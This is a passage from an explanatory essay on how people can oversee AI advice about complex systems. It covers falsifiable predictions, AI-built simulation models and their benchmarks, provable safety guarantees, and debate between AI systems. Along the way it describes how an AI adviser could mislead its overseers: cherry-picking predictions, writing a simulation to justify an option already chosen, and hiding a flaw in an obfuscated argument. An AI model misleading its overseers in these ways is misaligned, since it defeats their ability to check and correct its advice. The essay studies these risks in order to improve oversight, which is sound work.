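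The agency's first ten-year review led to a revised plan in 2023. The new plan brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and set 2040 as the date for choosing the long-term replacement or upgrade, which has to be working by 2070. The agency could make a change as big as the new 2050 deadline without starting again. But most of the expensive work lies ahead, so it is too early to say whether the plan protects London.

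Indicators still need interpretation. In the winter of 2013–14, staff closed the barrier 50 times, far more than usual. They made 41 of those closures because of heavy rain, keeping the tide out so that the swollen river had room to drain. Someone who saw only the total might have thought the sea was rising alarmingly.

### Predictions that would count against the advice

Like the Thames plan, an AI adviser could list what should happen over the next few years if its recommendation is sound, what would suggest that it isn't, and what the overseer should do in that case. The overseer could check those predictions without being able to simulate the system.

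The choice of predictions matters a great deal, because an adviser can build a fine record from ones that would come true anyway. Evidence should shift an overseer's confidence according to

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid E)}{P(\text{unsound} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{sound})}{P(E \mid \text{unsound})}$$

where $E$ is the predicted event. Suppose the overseer starts out thinking that a plan is as likely to be sound as not. If $E$ has a 90% chance when the plan is sound and 85% when it isn't, seeing it happen raises the overseer's confidence from 50% to only 51%. If the chances are 90% and 30%, it rises to 75%. World3's fit with past data was weak evidence of a collapse because a milder scenario fitted about as well.

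For the clinic, the useful prediction is the number of weekly referrals. An adviser who expects it to stay at 110 after the new staff start should say so, and say that an average above 115 over three months would count against the plan. With the loop from the earlier example, referrals average about 116 a week in the second three months. Random variation could easily move that average by three, so a single high average is a warning rather than proof. But it comes at week 78, half a year before the two-year result, which gives the manager time to speak to the family doctors or book extra capacity elsewhere.

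Overseers should ask a rival adviser to help choose the predictions. The rival has a reason to look for predictions on which the two plans disagree, whereas the original adviser may prefer safe ones. Someone also has to write down the thresholds in advance, because people can always explain away a bad number afterwards.

### Corrections that come too late

This approach depends on being able to change course, which some choices don't allow. If a council lets developers build on the only suitable site for a future barrier, measuring the sea carefully for the next 30 years won't get the site back. Reserving the land keeps the option open, but the council gives up other uses for it. Other choices, like the British probation contracts, can be reversed only at a high price.

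Long delays cause trouble even when the choice is reversible. Carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be warming the planet long after people have learned how much harm it does. If a government waits for clear damage before cutting emissions, the carbon dioxide that caused the damage is already in the air. The threshold for action therefore has to come well before the harm, and the government has to set it using the same uncertain models that the plan was supposed to make less important.

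People may not notice that they have crossed a threshold until years afterwards. Suppose the sea off the Thames has risen by 20 centimetres when the rate jumps from 5 millimetres a year to 10. Average sea level also varies from year to year, say by about 3 centimetres either way, so it takes about 12 years of measurements to distinguish the new rate clearly from the old one. By then the sea has risen by 32 centimetres. In the invented example, the latest safe moment to order a new barrier was at 25 centimetres, seven years earlier.

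## Simulation models built by AI for people to inspect

If people can miss the last safe moment to act while they wait for measurements, an overseer needs a way to examine advice before following it. One proposal is for an AI adviser to provide a working simulation model with its recommendation. People would check the model's assumptions and a computer would work out their consequences, so nobody would have to simulate the system in their head.

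The strongest case for having AI build simulation models that people can inspect comes from the BEAMS initiative at the University at Buffalo, which tests AI tools that do this. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) argue in *BEAMS* that nobody can use AI responsibly on society's problems "unless it explicitly constructs simulation models". Modellers already have methods for explaining a simulation's behaviour, so people could find out why an option looks good even if the AI's own reasoning is opaque. Schoenberg works for isee systems, which sells modelling software, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the initiative publishes its tools and tests for anyone to rerun.

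Simulation software also reliably draws a stock's path from its flows, a task on which AI models lost marks in the exam study. But an AI could choose an option first and write a simulation to suit it, so having a simulation doesn't guarantee that the recommendation came from it. The overseer should at least run the other options through the simulation and see whether the recommended one still comes out best.

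### From a paragraph to equations

The initiative's software, sd-ai, sends a description of the problem to a language model and gets back a list of causes and effects in a fixed format. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) describes each entry as a cause, an effect and a sign. A plus means the two change in the same direction, and a minus means they change in opposite directions. Suppose the description says that more fish produce more young, that boats catch more when there are more fish, and that fishing leaves fewer fish.

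| Cause | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | Births | + |
| Births | Fish | + |
| Fish | Catch | + |
| Catch | Fish | − |

Multiplying the signs around a loop shows whether the loop amplifies change (plus) or opposes it (minus). The loop between fish and births gives a plus, and the one between fish and catch gives a minus. A single wrong sign turns one kind of loop into the other. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 of 24 tests because it got the sign wrong in sentences of the form "the less X, the fewer Y". The sign there is a plus because both quantities fall together, which confuses many students too.

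A diagram can't make forecasts, so to build a simulation the AI also has to decide which quantities are stocks and which are flows, and write an equation with numbers for each. The diagram would have the same plus sign between fish and catch whether doubling the fish doubled the catch or raised it by 1%. Much of what an overseer should question is therefore added at this second stage.

### What the tests found

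Some of the BEAMS tests use invented words, so the AI can't rely on what it read in training. A program makes up nouns, links them in simple sentences, and keeps the correct diagram as an answer key. Other tests describe real situations, such as a pandemic, and check whether the AI's model includes the variables and links that experts consider essential. In others, the AI has to find known errors in a model, or explain which feedback loop drives the model's behaviour and when another takes over.

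Metcalf and Schoenberg ran these tests with seven language models from Google and Anthropic. The table gives the fewest and the most tests that any model passed.

| Task | Causal diagrams | Simulation models | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate sentences with invented words | 20–24 of 24 | 7–8 of 9 | – |
| Add to a model without breaking it | 5–8 of 8 | 4–8 of 9 | – |
| Include the causes that experts require | 0–1 of 3 | 1–2 of 3 | – |
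| Follow instructions about size and content | 12–16 of 18 | 6–12 of 18 | – |
| Handle known errors | – | Repaired 0–3 of 7 | Explained 5–7 of 7 |
| Explain a model's behaviour | – | – | 3–5 of 6 |
| List the steps for building a model | – | – | 2–4 of 4 |

The tools did best at discussion and at simple diagrams, where the answer was mostly in the text they received. They did much worse at supplying real causes and at repairing equations. Three tests are too few to measure causal reasoning precisely, since one more pass adds 33 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained all seven errors when asked to discuss the models but repaired none of them when asked to edit the equations. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest passing the explanations to the editing tool. These systems review models better than they build them, which is fairly good news for an overseer, although the errors in the tests were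 mistakes in existing equations, not missing causes.

Two of the tests are less demanding than they sound. In the explanation test, the AI receives conventional software's analysis of which loops dominate at each point, so it mostly has to report that analysis correctly. The causal-reasoning test ignores extra links, so a diagram with every required cause and a dozen false ones would pass.

All seven language models date from early 2026 or earlier, and scores have been rising quickly. The 11 models in the 2025 study passed about half of the invented-word diagram tests on average, while each of the later seven passed at least 83%. But the newest and most expensive models weren't consistently the best, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had the top overall score on diagrams. *Evaluating the Capabilities of AI-Enabled Tools to Build and Edit Models*, which tested simulations made of several linked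 modules, found that performance fell as the tasks became more complex. A simulation of a whole hospital would need many such modules.

A hospital may also not want to send its data to an outside company. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, compared models that run on a company's servers with open models that ran on a single powerful desktop computer. The company-hosted models passed 40 to 47 of the 53 diagram tests, and the best local model, Kimi K2.5, passed 41. But Kimi passed only one of the eight tests that required adding to an existing diagram while keeping every old link. If an overseer approved a diagram and then asked for a small change, the new version could be missing approved links, so it would be wise to have a computer compare the two versions.

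Leitch also ran DeepSeek V3.2 in two setups with different supporting software. The model passed 37 of 53 tests in both, but followed instructions in 11 of 18 tests in one setup and 17 of 18 in the other. As with the beer-game agents, an organisation should test the exact setup it plans to use.

### A good model of the wrong system

An AI can also write a sound model of something other than the system it was asked to model. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the team behind the SysMoBench benchmark describes asking Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines. The result looked polished and ran without errors, but it described the general method from a well-known research paper and included very little about how Etcd implements it.

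SysMoBench tests AI-built models of 11 computer systems. It checks whether each model's syntax is correct, whether it runs, whether it matches records of what the real program did, and whether it has the safety properties it should have. The leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on matching the real program and 41% on the safety properties. In one case, the real program replaced a machine's old vote when a new one arrived, while the AI's model kept both, so it could produce vote counts that the real program never would.

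The same team has since built a specialised agent, Specula, that gets full marks on both of the harder checks. This suggests that AI can learn to model a particular system closely when it can read the code and test its model against the system's real behaviour. But the comparison covers only what the program did while someone was recording it. The clinic has no source code, and nobody can run it a thousand times. An AI asked to model it could easily produce a textbook waiting list that leaves out the loop through the local family doctors.

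### Inspecting a small fishery model

Modellers have had standard tests for simulation models since at least 1980. Schoenberg and colleagues point out that a model built automatically doesn't necessarily go through them. An invented fishery shows what the tests can find. Its waters hold 8,000 tonnes of fish, and an AI adviser recommends licensing 50 boats, based on this model:

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + 0.4\,F_t\left(1-\frac{F_t}{10{,}000}\right) - 18B$$

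$F_t$ is the fish stock in year $t$, in tonnes, and $B$ is the number of boats, each of which catches 18 tonnes a year. The middle term is natural growth, which stops when the stock reaches 10,000 tonnes, the most the waters can support. With 50 boats, the model predicts that the stock will settle at about 6,600 tonnes and that the fleet will catch 900 tonnes every year.

A person inspecting the model should check the units first. If the AI had found a figure of 1.5 tonnes per boat per month and entered it unchanged, the model would subtract a monthly catch from yearly growth and predict 9,800 tonnes of fish, nearly as much as the sea can support. Software that tracks units would flag the mismatch, unless the AI had also labelled the figure as yearly.

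The model also has to account for every tonne of fish taken from the sea. Suppose the 18 tonnes comes from harbour records, but crews throw one fish in ten back dead. A plan to land 900 tonnes a year would then remove 1,000 tonnes from the sea. That is the most the stock can ever grow in a year, so a plan that looked sustainable would leave no margin for a bad year.

Extreme values reveal a different mistake. If the stock starts at 500 tonnes, it grows by 190, the boats catch 900, and the model ends the year with −210 tonnes of fish. The equation has lost the link between fish and catch that was in the diagram. A better version has each boat catch 0.225% of the fish, which is still 18 tonnes at today's stock:

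$$F_{t+1} = F_t + 0.4\,F_t\left(1-\frac{F_t}{10{,}000}\right) - 0.00225\,B\,F_t$$

The stock now settles at about 7,200 tonnes with 50 boats, and the yearly catch at about 810.

Neither version includes the boats' owners, who use the money from good catches to buy bigger engines and better sonar. These lead to bigger catches, in an amplifying loop. If this raises each boat's catching power by 5% a year, that power doubles in about 14 years and triples in about 23. The growth rate of 0.4 is also only an estimate. The table shows how many tonnes of fish would eventually remain with 50 boats.

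| Catching power of each boat | Growth rate 0.4 | Growth rate 0.3 | Growth rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 7,190 | 6,250 | 4,380 |
| Doubled | 4,380 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Tripled | 1,560 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who tested different growth rates in a model that left out the owners would see only the top row and conclude that 50 boats were safe in every case. The fleet's records might not help either, because at a growth rate of 0.4, doubling the catching power raises the long-run catch from 810 tonnes to 980, so the plan would seem to be going better than expected.

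Some of this work is mechanical, and some needs a person who knows fishing.

| Check | What a computer can do | What needs expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Confirm that they match in every equation | Notice a number with the wrong label |
| Conservation | Confirm that stocks change only through their flows | Know about losses that nobody records |
| Extreme values | Run the model with almost no fish or far too many boats, and flag impossible results | Spot results that are possible but unrealistic |
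| Omitted loops | List the loops that are in the model | Know which loops are missing |
| Sensitivity | Vary every number and report when the recommendation changes | Choose realistic ranges |

An overseer without technical training could insist on everything in the middle column, and another AI could run most of it in minutes. The right-hand column is harder to delegate. A fisherman with no mathematical training might be the best person to ask about sonar, so inspections should include people who work in the system as well as modellers. Some disagreements would remain, as they did over DICE's discount rate after everyone had read the equations.

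### Proving that a plan is safe

Running a model tests only the cases that somebody tries. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes mathematical guarantees that cover every case. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification in the world model, or at least that the chance of it failing to do so is below a fixed limit. Nobody has to trust or understand the AI that wrote the proof, because a flawed proof would fail the check.

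The fishery is simple enough to show this. Let the specification be that the stock never falls below 4,375 tonnes, and let the growth rate $r_t$ take any value between 0.2 and 0.4, changing every year. With 50 boats at today's catching power, the improved model becomes

$$F_{t+1} = F_t\left(1 + r_t\left(1-\frac{F_t}{10{,}000}\right) - 0.1125\right)$$

The worst growth rate is 0.2. At that rate, more fish this year always means more fish next year, for any stock up to 10,000 tonnes. The worst starting point is therefore the lowest, 4,375 tonnes, where growth of 0.2 × 0.5625 = 0.1125 exactly replaces the catch. A stock that begins the year at 4,375 tonnes or more therefore ends the year at 4,375 tonnes or more, and the same argument applies the year after. This argument covers every possible sequence of good and bad years, which no number of simulations could do.

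Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. Causal models that AI helps to write and experts fully audit are at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of ecosystems or the world economy by hand.

For human behaviour, which is even harder to predict, they suggest listing everything that people might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. This can make the plan much more restrictive. If boat owners might triple their catching power, for example, the same proof permits 16 boats instead of 50. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone could reliably set such limits on human psychology. The guarantee is worthless if the limits are too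 narrow to cover what people actually do, but hardly any plan will pass if they are very wide.

### ARIA changes direction

The British research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. ARIA originally planned to use advanced AI to help experts model complex real-world systems. A "gatekeeper" AI would then use such models and proofs to reduce risks from other AI systems.

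General-purpose AI improved faster than the programme's designers expected. In November 2025, ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and ARIA invites further applications for cybersecurity work on its *Funded projects* page.

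Ammann's new plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, drops early international agreement about gatekeepers. Cybersecurity is urgent, and proofs have already worked there. In an American military programme, verified software, including software on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Ammann still hopes to extend verification to power grids, supply chains, epidemics and the economy. For scientific models, however, she writes that the aim of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency. That is a big concession for anyone who wants advice on such systems, because consistent advice can still be wrong, as it was when the adviser overlooked the clinic's referral loop.

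In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said the work on world models had so far produced mostly theory. He expected useful tools for supply chains and power grids by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish. He estimated that only 5% to 12% of economic output comes from tasks that people could specify precisely enough to accept answers from an AI they didn't trust at all. In late 2026, an overseer can already get a simulation model from an AI, but not a proof that a hospital plan is safe.

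### The limits of a proof

The proof about the fishery is correct, but the fish could still die out because the proof assumes that catching power never changes. Nothing inside the model could reveal that this assumption is false. Decades before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) raised this objection in general form in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system because such systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect the result.

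Matching observations doesn't solve the problem, because models that fit the same data can still diverge later, as World3's scenarios do. Starting from a stock of 8,000 tonnes, the two versions of the fishery model differ by only about 30 tonnes after two years. But if disease cut the stock to 500 tonnes, the first version would predict extinction and the second a recovery. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that a successful prediction can only partly confirm a model, and that models are mainly useful for guiding thought.

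Part of this dispute is about what "validation" means. Rykiel noted in *Testing ecological models* (1996) that some researchers consider validation essential, others consider it impossible, and others think a model can only be shown to be wrong. Oreskes and colleagues are right that validation is impossible if it means showing that a model is true, but people routinely test whether a model is good enough for a particular use. The fishery model might be good enough for setting next year's catch but useless for issuing 30-year licences.

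Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1% chance of going wrong in any year, a 30-year guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. With a 0.1% chance, the figure is about 97%. This arithmetic is useful, but someone has to estimate the annual chance of error, and it is hard to quantify the chance that the model leaves out a feedback loop.

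They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably. That may be a fair answer about an AI trying to seize power, but it doesn't help much with ordinary bad advice, which an AI can give without understanding fish or family doctors.

Their best reply, which resembles one from DICE's supporters, is that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to want the model, but the guarantee is still no stronger than its weakest assumption.

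People can also monitor whether written assumptions still hold. Ammann's plan includes checking incoming observations against the world model and raising an alarm when they stop matching. A critic of guaranteed safe AI thought monitoring an excellent idea, but pointed out that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need it. In the fishery, regulators would need to watch the share of the fish that each boat catches, which they can estimate from landings and surveys. If that share grew by 5% a year, it would be 22% higher after four years. With reasonably accurate surveys, regulators could notice that the proof no longer applied about ten years before catching power doubled.

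## Debates between AIs before a human judge

In the fishery, only someone who knew about fishing could notice that the model left out the owners' new sonar. An overseer who can't find such a person could use a second AI, rewarded for finding what the first one missed. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one AI's win is the other's loss, each gains by exposing the other's errors.

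The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second AI replies that a faster passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge prefers Bali again. Comparing every destination would take thousands of arguments, but the judge hears only the few that matter most to this choice.

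The method is especially efficient for long calculations. One AI states the result at the end and at the halfway point. The other says which half contains an error, and the first then states the result at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single step. It takes four halvings to search 16 steps and 20 to search a million. Irving and colleagues proved that if both AIs argue perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. They called this an analogy, since real judges and AIs are far from perfect.

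### A fishing quota

Suppose a bay holds 2,000 tonnes of cod, and the government plans to cut the yearly catch from 700 tonnes to 520. An AI adviser predicts that the stock will recover, reaching 4,710 tonnes in 16 years. Many people would also expect a recovery, because boats will be catching a quarter less. A second AI, the critic, predicts that the cod will be gone by then.

The judge asks the adviser for its forecast at the halfway point, and the critic says which half is wrong. Here the critic always picks the earlier half.

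| Year | Adviser's forecast (tonnes) | Critic's forecast (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,710 | 0 |
| 8 | 2,660 | 1,370 |
| 4 | 2,220 | 1,790 |
| 2 | 2,090 | 1,910 |
| 1 | 2,040 | 1,960 |

After four halvings of the disputed period, the AIs disagree only about next year. For the stock to rise from 2,000 to 2,040 tonnes while boats take 520, the cod would have to add 560 tonnes. The fisheries agency's surveys show that a stock of this size adds 480. That is less than the catch, so the stock will shrink and the adviser loses.

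The critic would still have exposed the error if the adviser had given the correct figure for year 1, because the false recovery would then have had to start later and the critic would have picked the later half. If the adviser had been right, the critic would have had no false step to point to.

This could get round stock-flow failure, because the judge only has to compare two flows, not imagine 16 years of fishing. Most of the Helsinki participants could make that comparison when the researchers asked them directly. But a judge who gets it wrong will choose the wrong winner, however good the debaters are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for such errors by making its mathematical guarantees depend partly on how often a person carries out a check incorrectly.

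### Where the method breaks

The judge could settle the argument about the quota because a survey had measured the regrowth. Without a survey, the judge would have only the AIs' estimates. Both AIs used the growth formula from the earlier fishery model, but the critic set the regrowth rate at 0.3 and the adviser set it at 0.35. The debate has reduced a disagreement between 4,710 tonnes and none to a disagreement about the regrowth rate, which is progress because the government now knows what to measure. But neither AI can prove its rate by arguing, and their forecasts for next year differ by only 80 tonnes, which a fish survey could easily miss.

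A single year also becomes hard to check when many causes interact. Suppose regrowth would normally be 600 tonnes. Warmer water alone would cut it by 10%, to 540, and heavier fishing of the cod's prey alone would do the same. In either case, regrowth would still exceed the catch of 520. But the two together would cut it to 486 (600 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the stock would shrink. A judge who heard only about the water or only about the prey would approve the quota. A good critic would point out the combination, but 20 such causes have more than a million combinations. Irving and colleagues thought that following one line of argument works perfectly when the considerations add up, but weren't sure that it works in general.

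Randomness causes another problem. Suppose one year in four is good enough for the cod to add 560 tonnes. An adviser could assume 16 good years in a row, and a judge who examined any one year would find it believable. If the years are independent, the chance of such a run is about one in four billion. A critic could point out the improbable run here, but Irving and colleagues doubted that there is always such a visible sign of error, and left the problem open.

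### Experiments with a hidden text

Debate is only useful if people can get good answers from AI systems that are sometimes wrong. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2022) tested whether they can, without using debate. Participants could question a chatbot while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read.

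| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its long chains of reasoning, a useful warning for anyone seeking advice about a complex system. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The results cover only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one in each group who did better alone than the chatbot. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn how to question the chatbot, but nobody can give an overseer that kind of feedback about a 16-year forecast.

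Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't see the story, but software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers also tested *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges who questioned a consultant were right 78% of the time.

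These debates worked partly because the judges could rely on the quotations. In a further test, Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was less accurate when given only the arguments than when given both arguments and quotations, and most accurate when given only the quotations. They warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

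*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much of the gain depended on the hidden text. The study used AI judges on nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read, and there debate clearly helped all but the weakest judge. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and everybody had the same information. On the five of these that used only text, the two judges most like a weaker overseer gained little or nothing from debate, while the weakest judge and a judge as capable as the debaters did better without debate. On the sixth, which included images, debate made no significant difference.

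So nearly all the dependable gain in that study came from giving judges facts they lacked. Even then, judges who could read the article did better than judges who heard a debate about it. A debater can quote last year's economic statistics or the latest fish survey, but no text contains the unemployment rate for 2035. Khan and colleagues suggest that other subjects will need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. For the cod, the nearest equivalent would be a simulation that both debaters had to use, and the judge would then depend on the simulation being right.

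### Human judges without the story

Two later experiments used questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged scientific claims about the disease. The debaters could cite reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The debaters had no text hidden from the judges, but the AI model playing them had been trained extensively and probably knew more about the subjects than the judges did.

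| | Right without help | Right after hearing one AI | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 49% | 58% |

The first column gives the starting point for the debate groups. In the two later studies, the consultancy groups started at 61% and 51%, so hearing one AI didn't help them. Debate helped even without a hidden text, so Kenton and colleagues' results with AI judges may underestimate how much it helps people. But the judges in the last study did only slightly better than chance.

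Carro and colleagues got the best results by combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones. With this method, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Weaker AI models were unreliable substitutes for human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

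The results for consultancy matter because an overseer today usually hears from a single AI. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for the wrong one ended with the right answer in only 49% of sessions. Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant its answer, but a real adviser would usually argue for what it believed. Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that chose their own answer, and their AI judges were just as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. When the AI faced an opponent, the judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

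*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar weakness in people. People who were unsure of an answer were persuaded equally well by AI models arguing for true and false claims. They resisted false claims better when they were already confident in the truth, but 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who is sure that a smaller catch must mean more fish could resist a correct adviser just as strongly.

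It isn't clear whether debate will keep working as AI improves. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found only a small benefit from stronger debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) compared several oversight methods and found that debate had the highest success rate, but that every method became less successful as the AI under supervision got stronger.

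The questions in all four debate studies had known answers. None of the studies asked judges to compare forecasts or policies, or to work out how a stock would change. The department store task would be an easy place to start. Two AIs could argue about when the store was emptiest, which most of the MIT students got wrong on their own. If debate helped, that would show that people can overcome the correlation heuristic when they know both flows. An experiment on real policies would be much harder to run, because somebody would have to know which policy was better.

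### Wrong arguments with no visible flaw

Debate also assumes that an AI that knows an argument is wrong can show where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to explain why an AI sometimes can't.

Suppose one AI claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The second AI can run a quick test that shows the number almost certainly isn't prime, but the test doesn't find the factors. The first AI splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of those claims are true. The second AI has to identify the false one, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time. If it guesses, the first AI splits the chosen range into ten more. After four rounds, the second AI has a one in 10,000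 chance of having chosen the range that contains the factor every time.

Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had appeared in debate experiments without anyone planning them.

An adviser could defend the cod quota in the same way, with 200 claims about currents, larvae, predators and prices. The critic might know that similar stocks have nearly always shrunk when fished this heavily, and conclude that at least one claim is wrong. But if every claim looks reasonable, the critic can't point to a specific error, and a judge who expects one will side with the adviser.

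### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let the critic say how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The *prover* makes the argument and the *estimator* assigns the probabilities. A debate works like this:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
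3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A computer works out what these probabilities imply for the larger claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. If it differs in the other direction, the estimator gains.
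5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimator's last probability was from the verdict.

On average, the prover's reward in each round is

$$\frac{s\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})}{\rho^{k}}$$

$p_{\text{old}}$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the one its latest answers imply. In the last round, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. $s$ is 1 if the prover said $p_{\text{old}}$ was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. $k$ is the number of rounds left. $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, and is normally above 1, so the rewards grow towards the end. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees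 with the estimator's opening probability.

Suppose the prover makes ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator says from the start that the main claim is false. It then gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true, while saying that one of the ten must be false. These answers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing. The prover then picks one claim, which is probably true, so the estimator's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gets very little reward for obfuscation and would do better by answering the original question correctly.

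An estimator can't win by rejecting everything either. If the claim is true and the estimator keeps giving false probabilities, the human judge will expose them at the end. If it switches to accurate probabilities partway through, these will contradict its earlier answers. In both cases an honest prover gains more than it lost in earlier rounds, because later rounds carry larger rewards.

### Small errors that add up

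That last result requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some fairly small $\rho$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug show that it works. If two-thirds of them do, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. By contrast, if an argument needs ten claims to all be true, an error in any one of them can make the conclusion wrong. A 2% chance of error in each could then add up to a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so $\rho$ is 10.

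The number of debates needed before the AIs get a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With four rounds, that is about 256 debates if $\rho$ is 4 and 10,000 if $\rho$ is 10.

A prover defending a true claim loses if it cannot find a stable argument for it. A false claim still loses on average, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. These results about training are mathematical, not experimental, and assume that the human verdict in the last round is correct. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

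Advice about complex systems may not be stable. The cod forecast is a chain of 16 yearly claims, all of which must be true. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the forecast fails could be as high as 16%. At 5% a year, it could be as high as 80%. Long chains like this are common in forecasts of economies and ecosystems, where each year's forecast starts from the previous year's result.

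Some advice has enough margin to survive this. If the government cut the catch to 300 tonnes, the stock would grow next year unless the surveys had overestimated regrowth by more than half. Each yearly claim would be much safer, and so would the chain. The protocol should therefore work better for cautious plans than for those with little margin. Many overseers would welcome that, but if the true regrowth rate were 0.35, the larger quota would be sustainable and the fleet would give up 220 tonnes a year unnecessarily. An adviser might also find a different kind of stable argument, such as evidence from many similar fisheries, most of which recovered after similar cuts.

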